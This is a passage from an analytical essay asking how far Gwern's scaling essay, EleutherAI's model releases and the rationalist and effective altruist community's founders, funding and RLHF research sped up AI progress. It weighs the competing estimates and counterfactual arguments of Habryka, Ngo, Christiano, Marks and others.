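EleutherAI had the conviction about scaling that Gwern thought Google lacked, but it had hardly any money. In January 2021, it announced that the cloud company CoreWeave would supply chips for a model of GPT-3's size. Instead of payment, CoreWeave asked for public thanks, a compressed version of the model and the model's release to everyone. A global chip shortage then delayed the project. By June, EleutherAI's largest released model had 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-3. It performed about as well as OpenAI's smaller version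 of GPT-3.

EleutherAI defended its plans in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, arguing that some important safety research requires access to a large model's inner workings. It said models of GPT-3's size were evidently not catastrophic, so researchers should study them before more powerful ones arrived. EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters. It also claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper revealed how simple such a model was to build. "The only secret was that it was possible," the group wrote. EleutherAI used this point, which Wiener had made about the atomic bomb, to argue that one more release could do little harm.

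EleutherAI's founders also had motives besides safety. In a statement to the US Senate on EleutherAI's behalf, Stella Biderman said they felt OpenAI was stifling both innovation and research into GPT-3's limitations and biases by not releasing the model. Leahy told VentureBeat that models like GPT-3 were going to become a commodity whether or not EleutherAI released one.

The 99% figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is fairly strong for large companies, several of which were building bigger models than EleutherAI's by 2021. The reasoning is weaker for people who could not afford to train a model. Users downloaded the group's models more than 100,000 times in the first few months, and a start-up could build a product on one without paying OpenAI or raising money for a training run. If EleutherAI sped up investment, it probably did so among small companies using models much less capable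 than the best ones.

### A toy calculation

To take invented numbers, suppose the essay persuaded 20 people to become AI researchers two years earlier than they otherwise would have, in a field of 2,000. The field would then be 1% larger for two years. Extra researchers have to share computers and sometimes duplicate each other's work, so suppose progress speeds up by only half as much, or 0.5%. Over 730 days, that would gain 3.65 days.

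The table shows how the answer changes if one of the 20 recruits is worth 50 ordinary researchers, or if only 200 people in the field do work that matters for large models.

| Assumption | Extra researchers, in effect | Size of field | Faster progress | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruits | 20 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 4 days |
| One exceptional recruit | 69 | 2,000 | 1.7% | 13 days |
| Ordinary recruits, small field | 20 | 200 | 5% | 5 weeks |
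| One exceptional recruit, small field | 69 | 200 | 17% | 4 months |

Douglas's case is a reason to take the second and fourth rows seriously. If people at Google were right about him, he may have mattered more than all the other readers combined. But the figure of 20 recruits may be too high, because Jones could not name anyone else who had changed direction as he had. The gain would also be smaller if the laboratories had a fixed number of jobs and the essay only changed who got them.

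Because the calculation relies on a headcount, it fails if a recruit changes what a company spends. An engineer who persuades a chief executive to pay for a training run a year early can do more to speed up investment than many additional engineers.

### At most 30 months

Gwern's essay dates from the end of May 2020, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 30 months later, at the end of November 2022. If ChatGPT would have persuaded a company to invest anyway, the essay could have brought that decision forward by at most 30 months, and only if someone at the company read the essay and acted on it immediately. For a company that made its first large investment in May 2021, the limit is 18 months, or less if a competitor's model would have persuaded it before ChatGPT did.

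The limit applies to one company's decision, and AI as a whole would usually have sped up by much less. A company that starts 18 months early may spend that time catching up with OpenAI, without improving the best models. The new competition could still frighten the leaders into moving faster.

The limit does not apply to a company that ChatGPT would never have persuaded, or to one that would not have existed without the essay. It is also too low if the essay's readers led OpenAI to release ChatGPT earlier. If OpenAI would otherwise have released it in May 2023, the maximum for a company that the essay persuaded rises to 36 months, and every company that waited for ChatGPT also moved six months earlier than it would have.

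The essay could have mattered most in that way, but there is little evidence that it did. OpenAI's leaders believed in scaling before Gwern wrote about it, and Douglas went to work for Google. The essay might have had a more indirect effect through Anthropic, since a false rumour about the company reportedly hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Jones had joined Anthropic by then, but he credits GPT-3 with changing his career.

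## The wider charge: the rationalist community's part in founding and funding the labs

Critics who blame the rationalist community for speeding up AI usually point to its people and money, and rarely to an essay. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all drew founders, staff or early funding from the community or from effective altruism. Researchers who had gone into AI because they feared it also helped turn language models into products.

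Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this charge against his own community. In January 2023 his organisation, Lightcone, was closing an office in Berkeley that it had provided for people working on AI risk, and he told them he had great doubts about whether his work had been good for the world. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) includes his messages. He thought the community and its ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three companies, and had a "quite large counterfactual effect" on when advanced AI would arrive. He wrote that he would feel better about a world without the companies, though he was quite uncertain.

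### Introductions and early money

Yudkowsky originally wanted to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes Yudkowsky's strong influence on Thiel's early AI investments and credits him with inspiring one of DeepMind's co-founders and helping to connect the company to Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Thiel's venture firm became one of the company's first investors.

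Few investors would have funded an attempt at AGI in 2010, so Thiel's money was probably hard to replace. Hassabis didn't need persuading to work on AI. One LessWrong commenter listed him, with Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, among people who would have done so if LessWrong had never existed. Without the introduction to Thiel, he might have started DeepMind later or with less money.

OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015, when Google already owned DeepMind. Hagey describes conversations between Thiel and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, about DeepMind's progress. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which Musk's lawsuit later made public, Altman wrote that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Rationalist writing had helped spread worry about AI, but the founders could have worried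 about Google without it.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Microsoft invested more than 30 times as much two years later, so the grant can't have paid for much of the computing behind GPT-3. It may have mattered more as an endorsement, since OpenAI was recruiting safety researchers at the time.

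Anthropic's links to the community are much clearer. Dario Amodei and several colleagues from OpenAI founded it in 2021 and said they would put safety first. That May, Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime funder of AI safety work, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million. (FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.) They all invested before ChatGPT was released, when other investors had less reason to back a new language-model company.

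One person who replied to Habryka accepted the claim about Anthropic but doubted the rest. The commenter wrote that key people had talked about OpenAI at effective altruist events, but that this did not show OpenAI would not otherwise exist. On DeepMind, the commenter knew only that Yudkowsky had accidentally persuaded one of its founders to work on AGI. Hagey's account of the connection to Thiel points to a stronger link.

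### Altman's remark

Altman wrote on Twitter on February 3, 2023, that "eliezer [Yudkowsky] has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else," according to the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Hagey's reporting supports what Altman said about DeepMind. Altman was also in a position to know why he started OpenAI, although he can't speak for all his co-founders. His claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AI is only an opinion, and it is hard to believe. Sutskever helped build AlexNet and then directed much of OpenAI's research, and Thiel and Microsoft supplied money that Yudkowsky didn't have.

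Altman also had a reason to exaggerate. Yudkowsky was publicly accusing companies like his of endangering everyone, and saying that Yudkowsky had helped to create them was a convenient reply. Still, Altman's three examples are specific. They concern Yudkowsky's influence between about 2010 and 2015, and none of them depends on *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

### From safety research to chatbots

A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it more likely to answer. People choose the better answer in each of many pairs. Researchers train a second network to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from that network.

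Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published an early version in 2017, tested on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared short clips of the programs' behaviour and had to judge less than 1% of it. Christiano hoped such work would lead to ways of supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly.

Amodei wanted to try the method on language models, but GPT-1 was too weak. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI, that he told her in 2019 he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". His safety researchers therefore worked with Alec Radford, who had led GPT-1, on the larger models that became GPT-2. In April 2019, colleagues showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who had been sceptical about Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI. Hao writes that the demonstration swayed him just enough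 for the deal to go through. If she is right, work that began partly as safety research helped secure Microsoft's $1 billion investment, a year before Gwern's essay appeared.

Amodei then pushed to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues argued for smaller steps. Four of the researchers behind OpenAI's scaling-laws paper, including Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (henryaj, 2026), an effective altruist argues that nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training without such laws to make the results predictable. That is too strong, since Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, including some for language models. OpenAI's paper added a way to work out how large a model to train with a given amount of computing power.

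Safety researchers also took these ideas to DeepMind, according to *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) by Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI's safety team to DeepMind in October 2019, bringing an argument called "Language Is Enough". Hassabis had doubts about learning from text, and Irving answered that text contains the knowledge its writers gained by living in the physical world. Irving started work on Gopher with Jack Rae in 2020. GPT-3 helped to win more resources for the project, but Irving is far more likely than Gwern to have changed DeepMind's course, because he was making the case there months before Gwern's essay was published.

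By 2022 all three companies had used human feedback to build chatbots. Irving led the work on DeepMind's chatbot, Sparrow. Anthropic built the forerunner of Claude and presented it as a way to study safety directly. At OpenAI, several researchers concerned about safety had worked on WebGPT, which could look things up online, on the theory that this would make it more honest. Ngo reports that someone from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Hassabis had expected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

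### Would ChatGPT have worked without it?

Habryka guessed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had removed an obstacle to selling AI and so caused a huge rise in investment, and perhaps an arms race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano, who published a defence of the research in January 2023, thought ChatGPT's effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. He also argued that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt once they found out. For the same reason, he preferred that training transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because companies already spending heavily have less room for a sudden increase.

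Ngo finds this suspicious, partly because the original version of the defence did not mention ChatGPT. He points to an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to answers from a 175-billion-parameter model. He treats the larger model as one already trained on example answers, but OpenAI's headline comparison was with GPT-3 itself, which hadn't been, so it doesn't test Christiano's alternative. The small model may also have learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it, and Ngo accepted in the comments that allowing for this could greatly reduce its advantage.

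Ngo says that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had no RLHF and gave "fairly unhinged" answers, which suggests that RLHF made ChatGPT more pleasant to use. Bing's example doesn't show that investors would have ignored a ruder ChatGPT. Christiano may be right that imitation would have produced a popular chatbot, or Hassabis may be right that it would not have been good enough. Either way, RLHF probably brought a usable product forward by less than the full gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because imitation was available and needed no new discovery.

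Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on how to supervise AI on tasks people can't easily check, defended Christiano for studying the simple method first. He argued that unless researchers do this, they won't know whether a more elaborate method succeeds because of its new ideas or because it also uses people's ratings.

The overhang argument has held up less well. Ngo notes that spending on AI accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so early progress seems to have drawn in more hardware as well as using up the existing supply. He also objects that safety researchers used the argument to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on. One reply was that an earlier start still helps if AI begins to improve itself, because it will have fewer computers to use and will improve more slowly. This could justify accepting acceleration,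 but it isn't evidence that none occurred.

### How many years?

Habryka gave no number for his "quite large" effect. When a commenter asked whether he meant more than a decade, he said that seemed extreme and gave it a probability of perhaps 3%. Someone else, who was "very angry about what happened", guessed five years. A participant who had helped to revive LessWrong in 2017 had assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years, and was surprised that anyone thought the effect was so small.

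These guesses and some later ones differ in what they are about as well as in size:

| Guess | What came earlier | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 years | AGI, because of rationalists | None |
| 10–40 years | AGI, because of rationalists (one participant's idea of what others believed) | None |
| Less than 4 years | AGI, because of rationalists and effective altruists | Cheaper chips would have led others to try |
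| 2–4 years at most | AI progress, because of safety researchers | Other organisations had been scaling up since 2012 |
| At least a few years | A product like ChatGPT, because of OpenAI | Rivals held back until they saw ChatGPT |
| 3–5 months | AGI, because of Anthropic | Competition hurried the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 |

Nobody measured any of this, but the commenter who suggested less than four years did explain how a delay would end. Gamers would still have paid for better graphics chips. As the chips became cheaper, more people could have afforded to try large models, until one of them convinced an investor. A ten-year head start in thinking about AGI might then bring AGI forward by much less than ten years, because latecomers would have better hardware and could catch up quickly.

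The smallest estimate has a similar weakness, because it assumes that releasing a product a few months early brings AGI forward by at least as long. Another participant replied that this was a big leap, since research would have continued while OpenAI kept ChatGPT unreleased.

Habryka also had an indirect reason for thinking the effect was large: people worried about AI had been responsible for a surprising share of the progress towards it. He acknowledged that the community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas, and that they might have done well in AI without it, but he thought this explanation somewhat less likely.

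### "Someone else would have done it"

In 2025, a post on the effective altruism forum called Amodei and the colleagues who founded Anthropic "moderate accelerationists". It argued that they had sped up AI twice, first by scaling GPT at OpenAI and then by starting a company that competed with OpenAI on capabilities, and that no safety advance since then had been large enough to justify the acceleration. The writer acknowledged that the post was not a balanced analysis.

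The post cited Hao's reporting against the objection that another company would have built the same systems. Hao reported that Google's executives turned down a proposal by their head of research, Jeff Dean, to pool computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for something so vague. Huawei, Naver and other companies built models of GPT-3's size in 2021, but they are weak evidence for the objection because they were all following GPT-3.

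Before GPT-3, however, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had each built a language model several times larger than GPT-2, so they were also scaling up, though in smaller steps. Ngo, otherwise a severe critic of the safety researchers, thinks Hao is wrong to say that only OpenAI could have built GPT-3, because the price of computing kept falling. Without OpenAI, it seems more plausible that such a model would have arrived a few years later than that it would never have been built.

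His better objection to the reply is that the "someone else" was often another safety researcher. Suppose three safety-minded companies are ready to release a chatbot in November, January and March, and the first company indifferent to safety will be ready two years after the first of them. If the November company alone holds back, the first release is delayed by two months. If the January or March company alone holds back, the first release isn't delayed at all. Each could truthfully say that its own decision hardly matters, yet if all three held back, the delay would be two years. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were in roughly this position in 2022.

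Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and did not release it for fear of speeding up the race, and Ngo gives the company credit for this. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic's restraint gained little time. One commenter thought that holding back might have been a mistake, because a more careful company than OpenAI could have had ChatGPT's users and the political influence that came with them.

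henryaj compares the scaling researchers with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept his work quiet and urged colleagues to do the same, and he pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he thought Germany was building one. The AI researchers went straight to building, henryaj argues, though it was not obvious that anybody else wanted to spend millions on language models. The essay admits that the counterfactual is unknown and that all this might have happened anyway.

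Ngo says he cannot reliably judge whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. His main complaint is that safety researchers meant to advance safety faster than capabilities and did the reverse, which he calls "pessimization", and that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their aims should not have great power. Marks replied that useful safety work will always make AI easier to sell, since many of the faults that annoy customers are also safety faults, and that Ngo had barely counted the benefits. Current models, for example, write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and Marks thought they could easily have been more dangerous than they are. Ngo answered that he didn't think anyone could evaluate such counterfactuals reliably, a doubt that would also apply to estimates of how much the researchers sped up AI.

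Other defenders accept the acceleration and argue it was worth it. One wrote that having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was much better than what the writer had expected ten years earlier, when AGI looked likely to come from finance or from companies like Facebook that did not care about the danger. The participant who mentioned 10 to 40 years would not have given up LessWrong's whole history, including its explanation of why AI might be dangerous, to get five years back. This person thought that without the forum, people would have put about a hundredth as much direct effort into the problem. Another participant said that anyone who blames the community for the companies must count its benefits just as broadly.

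The economist Tyler Cowen was happier about the influence. In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, he quoted Habryka's remark about the three companies and wrote "Kudos to them!" He accepted Habryka's judgement without testing it, so his agreement adds no evidence about the size of the effect. He argued that interest in AI safety depends on AI progress, because people don't take the danger seriously until the systems improve. But he also called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. He wrote that the more they talked about catastrophe, the more AI would fall to the national security establishment, and he doubted that they would like what the establishment did with it.
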